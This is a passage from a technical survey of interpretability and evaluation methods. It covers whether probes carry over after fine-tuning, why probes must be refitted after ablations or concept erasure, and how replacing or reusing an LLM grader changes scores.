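The same problem affects other tools for reading activations. A tuned lens shows which next word a model favours at an intermediate layer. It applies an affine map to the activations there and passes the result through the model's own output layer. Belrose and colleagues introduced it in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) and found that a lens trained on a base model also worked well on a fine-tuned chat version. But a researcher who freezes the affine map and uses the new model's output layer has frozen only part of the instrument.

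A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Tsatsos summarises two tests of how well dictionaries trained on base models work on chat models. Kissane and colleagues replaced a layer's activations in the chat version of Mistral 7B with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict text remained. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, compared with 99.01% for one trained on the chat model. For an early Gemma model, however, the base dictionary reconstructed the chat activations poorly.

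Low average reconstruction error doesn't guarantee that each feature still means the same thing. Galichin and colleagues found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations only 7% to 8% worse across several model families, but that the features activated in different patterns. This matters for studies that interpret individual features, such as *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which keeps one autoencoder fixed and treats a rise in a feature's average activation as a sign that training amplified it.

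*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) argues that any change in the output of a fixed autoencoder reflects a real shift in the model's representations, because the autoencoder hasn't adapted. This is true, but the representations may only have rotated. A feature that reads the original direction would then seem weaker, even if the model represents the concept as well as before.

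Crosscoders are meant to track concepts whose directions change between the base and fine-tuned models. They learn one dictionary from both models at once, giving each feature a single activation but a separate direction vector for each model. If a feature's vector for the base model has almost no length, researchers may conclude that fine-tuning created the concept.

Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Robustly Identifying Concepts Introduced During Chat Fine-Tuning Using Crosscoders*, showed that many such features are not new. The usual training penalty favors small directions, so it can shrink the base direction to zero even when the concept is present in the base model. The crosscoder can also represent the same concept with different features in the two models. They found that both errors were common when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, and that a crosscoder with a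 fixed budget of active features made far fewer of them. So a crosscoder, which is also a refitted instrument, can make the models appear to differ where they don't.

### Why must the map stay simple?

Even an affine map is too flexible when there is little data. With 4,096 dimensions and at most 4,097 sentences, it can usually reproduce any set of target activations exactly, including shuffled ones, so the researcher has to check the map on sentences not used to fit it.

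More data doesn't solve the problem if the map can be nonlinear. Suppose the base model computes whether a sentence is true, and the fine-tuned model only stores the sentence's words. A sufficiently flexible map could recover the words from the new activations and do the base model's computation itself. The old probe would then work perfectly, even on new sentences, although the fine-tuned model no longer represents truth in a usable form.

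Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved a related and much more general result in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. To test whether a network follows a certain algorithm, researchers often map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They then replace one variable's value with its value from another input and check whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues showed that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can pass this test for any algorithm if the map can take any form.

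They also did this in practice with language models whose weights were random. The task was to finish sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but with a flexible enough map they matched an algorithm for it perfectly. Sutter's theorem relates networks to algorithms, while a carried probe compares two networks, but in both cases, if the map can do the computation itself, a good score may be due to the map rather than the model.

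A map can also be too simple. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) aligned five models with rotations and found that restricting the maps to rotations helped only at the final layer, where the models were most alike. If an affine map doesn't make an old probe work again but refitting the probe does, the property is still linearly decodable. The map may have missed a change that affects only certain sentences, such as those on the topic of the fine-tuning, or the refitted probe may be detecting something else that matches the labels.

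## Why must a probe be refitted after an ablation?

Researchers also use probes to decide what to remove from a model. They fit a probe for some property, project its direction out of the activations while the model runs, and measure how far the model's accuracy on a task falls. They take a large fall as evidence that the model needed the property, and little or no fall as evidence that it didn't. Both conclusions assume that the projection removed the property from the activations. Rerunning the original probe can't test this assumption, because the projection makes that probe fail even if the activations still contain the property.

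### The old probe has to fail

The probe's score is *w*·*h* + *b*, and its direction is *d* = *w*/|*w*|, where |*w*| is the length of *w*. The ablation replaces *h* with *h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*d*)*d*. Since *w*·*d* = |*w*| and (*h*·*d*)|*w*| = *w*·*h*, the new score is

*w*·*h*′ + *b* = *w*·*h* − (*h*·*d*)(*w*·*d*) + *b* = *b*.

If the probe that supplied the ablated direction also scores the sentences at the same layer, every sentence gets the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. This is true for any model, property or weights, even random weights.

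*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives an example of what the old probe can miss. Suppose the activations contain a label *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads only the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe can no longer recover *y*, but a new one can recover it perfectly from the second copy. Task accuracy collapses if the model's later layers read the first copy and stays the same if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the model needs *y*, because *y* is still in the activations.

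### Refitting the probes

Jiang tested this on three tasks in which a model must track something as it reads. In the parity task, it reports after each digit whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In the permutation task, it tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged. In the bracket task, it reports how many brackets are open, from 0 to 10. Jiang used small four-layer models of five types: a Transformer (the design behind most language models), the older recurrent designs LSTM and GRU, and two versions of Mamba, a newer recurrent design. Jiang trained each type four times on each task, for a total of 60 runs.

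The probes predicted the same label as the model. After Jiang removed the probe's direction, a new probe for the Transformer on brackets still scored 1.000. For Mamba on parity, the score went from 0.987 to 0.988. In 58 of the 60 runs, the new probe scored within 0.02 of the original. Removing all the directions of a multi-class probe at once didn't stop new probes from recovering either.

On brackets, the ablation lowered the Transformer's task accuracy by about a third, while the refitted probe performed as well as before. On parity and permutations, the ablation lowered the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Someone who didn't refit the probe would conclude that the models depend on the information for brackets but hardly at all for the other two tasks.

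### Removing directions until no probe works

Jiang replaced the single ablation with iterative nullspace projection, which *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced to remove information such as gender from word representations. The researcher fits a linear probe, projects out its direction, and fits a new probe, which has to find a different direction in what remains. The researcher projects out that direction too, and repeats the process until no new probe beats chance or the process reaches a preset limit. The researcher then deletes all the collected directions together while the model runs.

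Deleting many directions can damage a model regardless of what they encode, so Jiang also deleted random subspaces with the same number of dimensions. The table gives the loss as a share of the model's accuracy above chance, so a loss of 1 means accuracy falls to chance. Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M are pretrained language models that Jiang fine-tuned on the tasks, and the others are the small models.

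| Task and model | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy afterwards | Chance | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.500 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.500 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Pythia-160M | 140 | 0.538 | 0.500 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Parity, Mamba-130M | 255 | 0.635 | 0.500 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Brackets, Transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.091 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

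Removing a single direction had reduced Pythia's parity performance by 3.6% and Mamba-130M's by 0.02%, so the larger erasure reverses the conclusion. The bracket result is harder to interpret because 100 directions are most of the small Transformer's 128 dimensions, and removing even random ones does great damage. The difference is much clearer with 32 directions, where the loss is 0.829 for the probe's directions and 0.038 for random ones.

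These results are strong evidence against the single-direction test, but weaker evidence about what the models need. In nearly all the small models, Jiang erased parity at the last layer, after which only a normalisation step and a linear output layer remain. The output layer is much like a linear probe for the answer, so if no linear probe can read the answer, the model can hardly produce it. The bracket results are better evidence of how the model works, because the Transformer still had three layers in which to recover the count.

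The LSTM result has the problem Jiang set out to fix. A new probe still reads parity with 86% accuracy, yet the model has lost almost all its ability to do the task. The model's output layer has fixed weights, like a frozen probe, so it can fail while the information remains. In 12 of the 15 combinations of task and model type, at least some runs reached the limit of 100 removed directions before new probes fell to chance. With a limit of 256, new probes fell to chance in only 4 of 16 pretrained runs.

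One small Mamba run gave the opposite result. After Jiang removed 23 directions, a new probe scored 0.514 on parity, but the model's performance did not drop. Since this was the last layer, the activations must still have contained the answer in a form the probes missed. The size of the reversal in the small models is also uncertain, because an appendix gives single-direction losses on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the Transformer, while the main text gives 4.9%.

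### Amnesic probing

The idea of erasing a property and then watching the model's behaviour comes from *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020). The paper applied iterative nullspace projection to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from their context, and introduced the control of erasing an equal number of random directions.

A probe predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, but erasing this information raised BERT's word-prediction accuracy from 94.0% to 94.2%. Erasing the part of speech (noun, verb and so on) lowered it to 61.9%, while erasing random directions lowered it to 89.7%. So a probe can predict a property accurately even if the model doesn't use that property at that point.

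Removing random directions as a control doesn't show whether the erasure also removed something correlated with the property. Elazar and colleagues checked this by giving the model the correct part-of-speech labels and retraining the layers after the erasure. Accuracy rose to 97.3%, which suggests that the missing labels can account for the damage, though the retraining may have helped too.

They also fitted new probes at the layers after the erasure. When they erased part of speech in one of the first seven layers, probes at later layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers had rebuilt most of what linear probes could no longer detect. A model that keeps working after an erasure may therefore still be using the property, and a researcher has to refit probes at later layers to find out.

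The random control can fail when the erasure is very large. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. For two of the properties, deleting random directions did more damage than deleting the probe's directions. One of those properties was the words' grammatical roles, and erasing it used 779 projections, although BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions. Deleting 779 random directions leaves practically nothing, so the comparison could hardly have shown an effect.

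### One direction can be enough

Iterative nullspace projection needs so many directions partly because a probe's direction is often a poor one to erase. Suppose two activations both average +1 for true sentences and −1 for false ones, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5 in the first and 1 in the second. The best probe gives more weight to the less noisy activation, with weights proportional to (4, 1), and has an AUROC of 0.999. After an ablation along (4, 1), a new probe still has an AUROC of 0.85. Ablating along the difference between the two class averages, which points along (1, 1), would instead remove all information about truth.

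Belrose and colleagues proved the general rule in *LEACE* (2023), whose title stands for least-squares concept erasure. No linear probe can beat a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when every class has the same average activation. Their method meets this condition with the smallest possible average change to the activations:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − Σ^½ *P* Σ^−½ (*h* − μ).

Here μ is the average activation and Σ is the covariance matrix. The method rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, uses *P* to pick out the component along directions that correlate with the property, then converts that component back to the original scale and subtracts it. For a true-or-false property, there is at most one such direction. When used to remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT's activations, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of iterative nullspace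 projection removed 360 and still left some of the information.

Mean projection, an earlier method, removes the differences between class averages. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one such projection protected gender about as well as 35 rounds of the iterative method. In the BERT rerun by Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, both mean projection and LEACE passed the random control for all three properties. Jiang's result therefore shows that removing a fitted probe's direction is a poor test, but it doesn't settle whether a better-chosen single direction would have worked.

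The apparent effect of an ablation also depends on how much else it removes along with the property. Belrose's team erased part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The model's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an older method, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A researcher with only the older method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

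The constant-score problem returns when a probe is refitted after LEACE. He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear probe fitted optimally on the data used for the erasure has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on that data by construction. Only sentences outside that data can show whether the erasure worked.

Even when a probe's fair score is 0.5, information can remain within subgroups. In Jayabahu's game, suppose an erasure leaves only the prescribed answer, which equals the secret bit for allies and its opposite for rivals. With equal numbers of allies and rivals, a probe for the bit scores 0.5 overall, but a probe fitted on allies alone predicts it perfectly. He et al. found a milder case in chest X-rays. After LEACE, a probe could still detect which patients with the same diagnosis had a chest tube.

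They also proved that, when a property is associated with the task, any erasure that hides it from linear probes both overall and within each task class also destroys every linear signal for the task. Some of the fall in task accuracy can therefore come from that association. Their variant of LEACE equalises the averages within each task class and preserves more of the task signal.

Researchers now often combine LEACE-style erasure with random controls. *What Do EEG Foundation Models Capture from Human Brain Signals?* (2026) counts a property as causal only if erasing it hurts the model more than erasing a random subspace. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) matches its random erasures by energy, meaning how strongly the activations vary along the deleted direction. *The Confidence Manifold* predicts that AUROC will fall to chance if the erased subspace is necessary. Such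 a fall would show that the subspace is necessary for decoding whether an answer is correct, but not that the model uses it to answer.

### Other ways to ablate the wrong thing

Jiang found that the probe and the ablation may act on different activations. Each layer adds its output to a running total, but Mamba's software returns that output and the total before the addition separately. A researcher might therefore fit the probe on the old total and ablate the new one. The two totals differed by 31% of their length in the middle of the network and by over 90% near either end. Once Jiang used the same activations for both the probe and the ablation, the ablation at one layer of Mamba-130M caused a 46% loss on brackets, whereas an earlier analysis had found no layer where it did much damage.

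Standardisation can produce a direction along which the activations barely vary. To apply a probe trained on standardised activations to the original ones, a researcher divides each weight by that activation's spread. If two activations have equal weights but spreads of 1 and 0.01, the converted weights are 1 and 100. The direction then points almost entirely along the activation that barely varies, so deleting that direction changes almost nothing. On parity, Mamba-130M's activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one, so the loss of 0.02% doesn't show what the model needs. Jiang discards single-direction results when variation along the probe's direction is less than three times that along a random direction.

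When several layers tie for the best probe score, the result can depend on which one the researcher picks. On brackets, the small models' probes scored exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers. For Mamba, the layer chosen as best was layer 2 in two runs and layer 3 in the other two. The ablation lowered the probe's score by 12% to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3, so averaging over the runs makes a difference in layer choice look like variation between models. Jiang now takes the earliest layer within half a point of the best score.

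### Nonlinear information and unusual inputs

A linear erasure can leave information that a nonlinear probe easily recovers. In Ravfogel and colleagues' word experiment, erasure reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still reached 85.0%. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) makes such recovery harder by keeping fewer dimensions, which also risks removing more of the other information. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), earlier nonlinear methods offer only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

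The failure of one nonlinear probe doesn't show that the information is gone. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) reports a test in which neural networks fell to chance accuracy after an erasure, while a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, reached about 80%. The neural networks did about as well once a further step had reduced the number of dimensions, so the information had survived the erasure and they had failed to learn how to read it.

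Ablations can also damage a model by giving its later layers inputs they never normally receive. Suppose the activations along *d* average 6 for true sentences and 4 for false ones. The ordinary projection sets all activations along *d* to 0, far from both averages. LEACE would set both averages to the overall mean, which is 5 if the classes are equally common, though this may still be unusual in combination with the other activations. Ablating random directions of equal variance is a partial control. Jiang used this control for single directions and found losses of at most 0.4%, but for larger subspaces matched only the number of dimensions.

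Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that common interventions often push activations outside their natural distribution. Sometimes the difference has no effect on later layers, and sometimes it activates a pathway the model never normally uses. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four language models, so they knew which interventions worked only because of the planted pathways. On a task about pronouns, two standard measures of how far the changed activations lay from natural ones had AUROCs of only 0.21 to 0.46 at identifying these cases. Limiting later activations to their normal ranges exposed many of the pathways, but it did not reliably expose those in which each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural. Most of these experiments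 replaced or shifted activations instead of deleting them, but a deletion can cause the same problem.

### Why this does not contradict freezing

The claim that an ablation erased a property concerns every probe of a given class, so one successful probe is enough to refute it. That probe can be a frozen one, as it was under the strictest wording in Jayabahu's game. But a frozen probe can't succeed after an ablation along its own direction, so the researcher has to fit new probes and try the best available. That means fitting them on varied examples, including cases that separate the property from others, like the rival trials, and testing them on new data. If they all fail, the claim becomes more plausible, but only for the kinds of probe the researcher tried.

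## What happens to scores when the grader is replaced?

A new or altered grader may give different scores to the same outputs. A researcher can freeze a probe by saving a few thousand numbers, but freezing a grader means keeping an entire language model. That may be impossible if another company runs the model, and the company can retire or alter it without notice. Researchers also switch graders on purpose because they expect a newer model to grade better.

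Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured how scores change when a grader is replaced by a newer version. Old and new versions of three graders scored the same 348 research proposals, derived from machine-learning conference submissions, under the same instructions, so any systematic difference between the scores had to come from the grader. The graders were open-weight models, which anyone can download, so Zhang and Yang could fix the exact weights of each version.

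### Origin, order and resolution

Zhang and Yang describe version *v* of a grader by the formula

*s*ᵥ(*x*) = *g*ᵥ(*w*ᵥ·*z*(*x*) + *b*ᵥ).

Here *z*(*x*) is a list of assessments of proposal *x* on criteria such as soundness, evidence and novelty. The weights *w* set how much each criterion counts, *b* is a constant, and *g* is an increasing function that turns the result into a score. A new version of the grader can change any of these, and each change causes a different failure.

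Suppose the old grader weights soundness at 0.6 and novelty at 0.4. The last three columns show what a new version might do.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | *b* rises by 1 | Weights become 0.3 and 0.7 | *g* becomes nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6.4 | 7.4 | 5.2 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 | 7 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 6.0 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 7 |

A change in *b* is an origin failure. Every proposal moves by the same amount before *g* is applied, so their order stays the same and a researcher can calibrate, meaning convert old scores into new ones with a formula. A change in the relative weights is an order failure. Proposals B and C had the same old score but now differ by 1.5 points, so no formula that uses only the old score can predict both new ones, and the researcher has to rescore the proposals. If *g* becomes nearly flat, the scores no longer distinguish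 the proposals, which is a resolution failure. Neither calibration nor rescoring helps in this case, and Zhang and Yang recommend withholding the new grader.

The average score does not reliably show which failure has occurred. In the example, changing the weights reverses the ranking but moves the average only from 6.1 to 6.2. The origin and resolution failures both give an average of about 7.

We can treat *b* as an intercept, *w* as the loadings and the two versions as the groups in a factor model. This is an interpretation, since Zhang and Yang did not fit a factor model or estimate the weights. On this reading, an origin failure breaks scalar invariance and an order failure breaks metric invariance. The match is inexact because a changed loading on a single construct only stretches the scores, whereas a reversal requires a change in the relative weights of at least two criteria. Also,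 a uniform shift between two groups of people could reflect a real difference, but here it can't because the proposals are identical.

The formula assumes that both versions make the same assessments *z*(*x*). To check this, Zhang and Yang had another language model compare the versions' written explanations for proposals whose score had changed by at least a point. The explanations had the same substance in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. No human checked these comparisons, but they suggest that the versions often noticed different flaws.

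### What three upgrades did to the scores

Zhang and Yang set aside 48 proposals as anchors, including 12 known to be clean and 12 known to be flawed, and used the remaining 300 as a pool. Changes in the average are in standard deviations of the scores, and so is the separation between clean and flawed anchors. The rank correlation is 1 if two sets of scores put the proposals in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

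| | Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | Gemma 3 to 4 | Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change on the anchors | 0.31 more lenient | 0.30 stricter | 0.65 more lenient |
| Change on the pool | 0.33 more lenient | 0.11 stricter | 0.45 more lenient |
| Separation of clean and flawed anchors | 1.88 to 3.17 | 1.00 to 3.92 | 0.73 to 0.24 |
| Rank correlation between versions | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Rank correlation between two runs (old version, new version) | 0.70, 0.68 | 0.70, 0.82 | 0.34, 0.76 |
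| Share of the top 30% replaced | 37% | 39% | 59% |

Qwen became more lenient by about the same amount on the anchors and the pool, although many people expect newer graders to be harsher. Zhang and Yang classify this shift as mainly an origin failure. When they fitted a calibration formula on random samples of 40 or 80 proposals from the pool, the formula typically removed about four-fifths of the change in the average.

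Gemma's average score may not have changed, since the interval for the whole pool runs from 0.03 more lenient to 0.26 stricter. But the new version, Gemma 4, was 0.80 stricter on the third of proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 more lenient on the third they had rated highest, and these changes largely cancel in the average. Gemma 4 also separated clean from flawed anchors far better, and it agreed best with the reviewers among the six graders. An upgrade can therefore improve a grader and still make its new scores incomparable with its old ones.

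The new Mistral version gave 93% of the pool the same score. Its explanations still differed from proposal to proposal, and its lists of defects separated clean anchors from flawed ones better than the old version's did. When Zhang and Yang reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, the share of anchors with the most common score fell from 90% to between 50% and 73%. When the same version graded 48 pieces of code, its scores showed no such clustering. The failure therefore depends on the prompt and the material as well as the weights.

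Some of the turnover in the top 30% is noise. When Zhang and Yang ran the old Mistral version twice, 38% of its top 30% changed. Subtracting the average turnover between reruns leaves 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. That analysis puts Mistral's total turnover at about 34%, well below the headline 59%, so neither number is strong evidence. When 93% of proposals have the same score, the selection depends heavily on how the code breaks ties. The same tie-breaking makes the new Mistral version look extremely reliable, as only 2.7% of its top 30% changed between runs.

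### Would the same facts bring the scores together?

The scores may differ because the new versions have more knowledge. Zhang and Yang found that the new Qwen version could identify 29% of the proposals it was asked about, and the old one 12%. If this caused the gap in scores, giving both versions the same facts should close it. Zhang and Yang gave Qwen and Gemma a packet of facts about each proposal, and on other runs a packet of similar form with general facts about the research area.

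| Difference between versions, in standard deviations | Proposal only | With facts about the proposal | With general facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.32 more lenient | 0.24 more lenient | 0.15 more lenient |
| Gemma | 0.26 stricter | 0.23 stricter | 0.15 stricter |

The relevant facts hardly narrowed the gap, and the general facts narrowed it more, so the small improvement probably came from the format of the extra text. Zhang and Yang conclude that the two versions respond differently to the same information.

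The evidence only partly supports that conclusion. The published example of a packet describes the proposal's method and datasets, which both versions could presumably already read in the proposal. The packets also matched only about 5% of the flaws reviewers had identified. In a separate test, Zhang and Yang supplied lists of defects that matched 29% of those flaws. The lists seemed to narrow the gap for Qwen, but had little effect for Gemma and failed a preregistered test on Mistral. Nobody has tested whether an expert's account of each proposal's flaws would close the gap.

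### An audit before the new grader goes into use

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls, roughly enough for each version of the grader to score the 48 anchors twice. The audit checks for the most serious failure first.

| Failure | What triggers it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Over half the scores are identical, or the separation of clean and flawed anchors is below 0.30 | Withhold the new grader |
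| Order | The versions' rankings agree less than two runs of either version | Rescore, or keep the old grader |
| Origin | More than 10% of anchors cross the pass mark | Calibrate on the anchors |

They chose these limits after seeing much of the data, then tried them on two commercial upgrades. GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors, and 12.5% of the anchors crossed the pass mark, so the audit recommended calibration. Of the 220 pool proposals, 32.7% crossed the pass mark, and calibration reduced this to 19.1%. The larger DeepSeek model was more lenient than the smaller one by 0.42 standard deviations, and the audit again recommended calibration.

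However, the trial used only the triggers for resolution and origin. The two GPT versions' rankings of the anchors had a correlation of 0.85, below the 0.89 and 0.92 for reruns of each version, so the order trigger, taken literally, would have fired and called for rescoring. It would also have fired for Qwen. The trigger needs a margin for sampling error, because without one it will fire on almost any upgrade.

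Calibrating on a few anchors can also make the comparison worse. The old Gemma version scored every anchor between 6 and 8, so the anchors gave little evidence of how to convert lower scores. The fitted formula was 2.5 times the old score minus 11.67, which would turn an old score of 4 into −1.7. On the other proposals, the formula increased the difference between the versions' averages from 0.06 to 0.74 standard deviations. Rescoring is usually better for a before-and-after comparison, because a researcher who has saved the old model's outputs can have the new grader score them too.

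### Is a more accurate grader a safe replacement?

Higher accuracy is a good reason to switch graders, but newer or larger models aren't always more accurate. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compared eight graders on four sets of human judgments, using four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters and four successive MiniMax releases. Of 18 comparisons between neighbouring models in each series, only two showed a gain that survived correction for multiple testing. Both were between the 1.7-billion and 4-billion Qwen3 models, and on one dataset the larger model raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. No MiniMax release was reliably more accurate than the one before it, and no grader was best on all four datasets.

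Two equally accurate graders may not be interchangeable, because they can err on different items. If each is right on 80% of yes-or-no verdicts and they never err on the same item, they disagree on 40% of the items. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) found that switching graders left the gap between two models almost the same in one setting but changed which model came first in another.

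Better graders are also less biased, though not free of bias. Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers in each pair, which should not affect the verdict. The swap changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3 grader's verdicts and 14.7% of the newest MiniMax grader's. If the new model's answer always comes second, replacing one of these graders with the other could change the score because of this bias alone.

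Voting does little to protect a comparison from such errors. Yang and colleagues ran the smallest Qwen3 grader several times and took the majority verdict. Accuracy went from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five, because the runs mostly made the same mistakes. The researchers also let pairs of graders debate, which changed accuracy by up to 32 percentage points. But the code recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict, without logging how often this happened, so some of the apparent benefit of debate may have come from this default.

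### How much does an unchanged grader vary?

Before attributing a difference in scores to a new grader, a researcher needs to know how much the old grader's scores vary between identical runs. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) examined safety-testing software from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The software didn't set a temperature for its grader, so the supplier's default of 1.0 applied. On items near the pass mark, up to about half of 20 identical runs disagreed. Setting the temperature to 0 reduced the problem, but results for one or two of seven borderline items still changed, even when the grader was restricted to the most probable token at each step. Some newer Claude models no longer let users set the temperature at all.

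*Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) attributes this remaining variation to how suppliers run the models. Suppliers process many users' requests in batches, and rounding errors can depend on which requests share a batch. Some models also send each token through only a few of their parts, and which parts they use can depend on other requests. A small numerical difference can then change a close decision.

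Some graders vary much more than others. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), setting the temperature to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three newer models mark law essays three times at temperature 0. Claude 4.6 Opus was almost perfectly consistent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro were not.

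A stable average can hide changes in individual results. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had a fixed version of GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run with identical settings. The overall score moved by about one point, but the result (win, tie or loss) changed on 21.2% of prompts. A list of prompts on which a fine-tuned model "improved" would therefore include many where only the grading had changed. Averages can also be too noisy to distinguish models with similar scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public administration, the uncertainty from rerunning the grader was about as large as the typical gap between neighbouring models.

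### Did the system change, or the grader?

Suppose a company has a grader score its chatbot's answers every day, and the average score starts to fall. The chatbot may have become worse, or the supplier may have made the grader stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) distinguishes these causes using anchors, here old answers that people have already scored. The current grader rescores one of them at regular intervals. The anchors don't depend on the chatbot, so only a change in the grader can systematically alter the gap between its scores and the human ones.

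Li runs one test for a fall in the quality of new answers and another for a change in the gap on the anchors. If *y* is the grader's score and *h* the human score, both from 0 to 1, the rescaled gap is *g* = (*y* − *h* + 1)/2. Let *q* be its average before monitoring starts. To test whether the grader has become stricter, Li starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and after each anchor multiplies it by

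1 + λ(*q* − *g*).

The size of the bet, λ, depends only on earlier results. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches 100 is at most 1%. If the grader has become stricter, *g* tends to be below *q* and the stake grows. In the main experiment, Li tracks five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness, and tests each for both stricter and more lenient grading. That makes ten stakes, so the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, however long the monitoring lasts.

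Li's rule attributes the change to the grader if the anchor alarm goes off first, or within *W* answers after the quality alarm. If the quality alarm goes off and the anchor alarm has not gone off by the end of that wait, the rule attributes the change to the system. The wait matters because a stricter grader also lowers the scores of new answers, which can set off the quality alarm first.

Li tested the rule on streams of 1,200 answers, with a change after the first 300. The grader rescored one of 200 anchors after every fifth answer. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the rule correctly identified a grader change in all 60 runs. But the rule was unlikely to attribute this change to the system by mistake, because the new grader was more lenient overall and the quality test detects only falls.

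A stricter grading prompt was a harder test, because it did set off the quality alarm. The rule returned the verdict "grader" in 110 of 120 runs with *W* at 300, and in 91 with *W* at 50. In half of these runs the system had also become worse. Li still counts "grader" as the right verdict there, because the quality alarm can't be trusted once the grader has changed. A team would therefore have to re-establish its grader before it could detect the real decline. On a second dataset of summaries, the rule identified the new Gemini version in 50 of 60 runs and the stricter prompt in all 120.

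Li describes the usual practice as a rolling test that compares recent gaps with the original average at the 5% level after every new observation. Because each comparison is another chance to be wrong, this test raised a false alarm in 75% of streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for Li's anchor test. But Li's method needs enough anchors. With only 50 anchors and one rescoring for every 20 answers, the rule wrongly identified the system as the cause in 48 of 60 runs in which only the grader had changed.

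The size of a change on the anchors may differ from its size on other answers. In Zhang and Yang's study, Gemma's shift was 0.30 on the anchors and 0.11 on the pool, while GPT's was 0.45 on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool. A team that corrected its scores by the shift on the anchors would correct Gemma's by nearly three times the right amount and GPT's by too little. Li's test uses average gaps, so it could miss a change like Gemma's, which was stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. If the team's new answers were mostly weak, the quality alarm could go off without an anchor alarm, and the rule would attribute the change to the system rather than the grader. Choosing anchors that resemble the answers being monitored would help, as would testing weak and strong anchors separately, although separate tests require more anchors.

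### Separating the grader's effect from the intervention's

When both the model and the grader have changed, a researcher can use the design that Ho describes for tests and have both graders score both models. If the graders differ by the same amount on each model, subtracting that amount from the total change in score leaves the effect of the intervention.

Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a regression framework at the UK AI Security Institute that estimates these effects together with their uncertainty. One version of it has the form

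φ = β₀ + β₁(grader) + β₂(model) + β₃(grader, model).

Here φ is an underlying level of quality, and estimated cut-points convert it into a grade from 1 to 10. β₁ is how generously a grader scores overall, β₂ is the difference between models, and β₃ is any extra generosity from one grader towards one model. In a before-and-after comparison, β₂ would be the effect of the intervention. A researcher can add terms for answer length or individual questions, and include human graders.

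The framework also helps distinguish random disagreement from consistent bias. In one example, the graders' agreement was below zero on a standard measure, which would normally suggest their scores were useless. The regression showed that most of the disagreement came from human graders giving consistently higher scores, and agreement rose substantially once Dubois and colleagues removed that difference. Their examples use simulated data, so they illustrate the method but don't show how large such biases are in practice.

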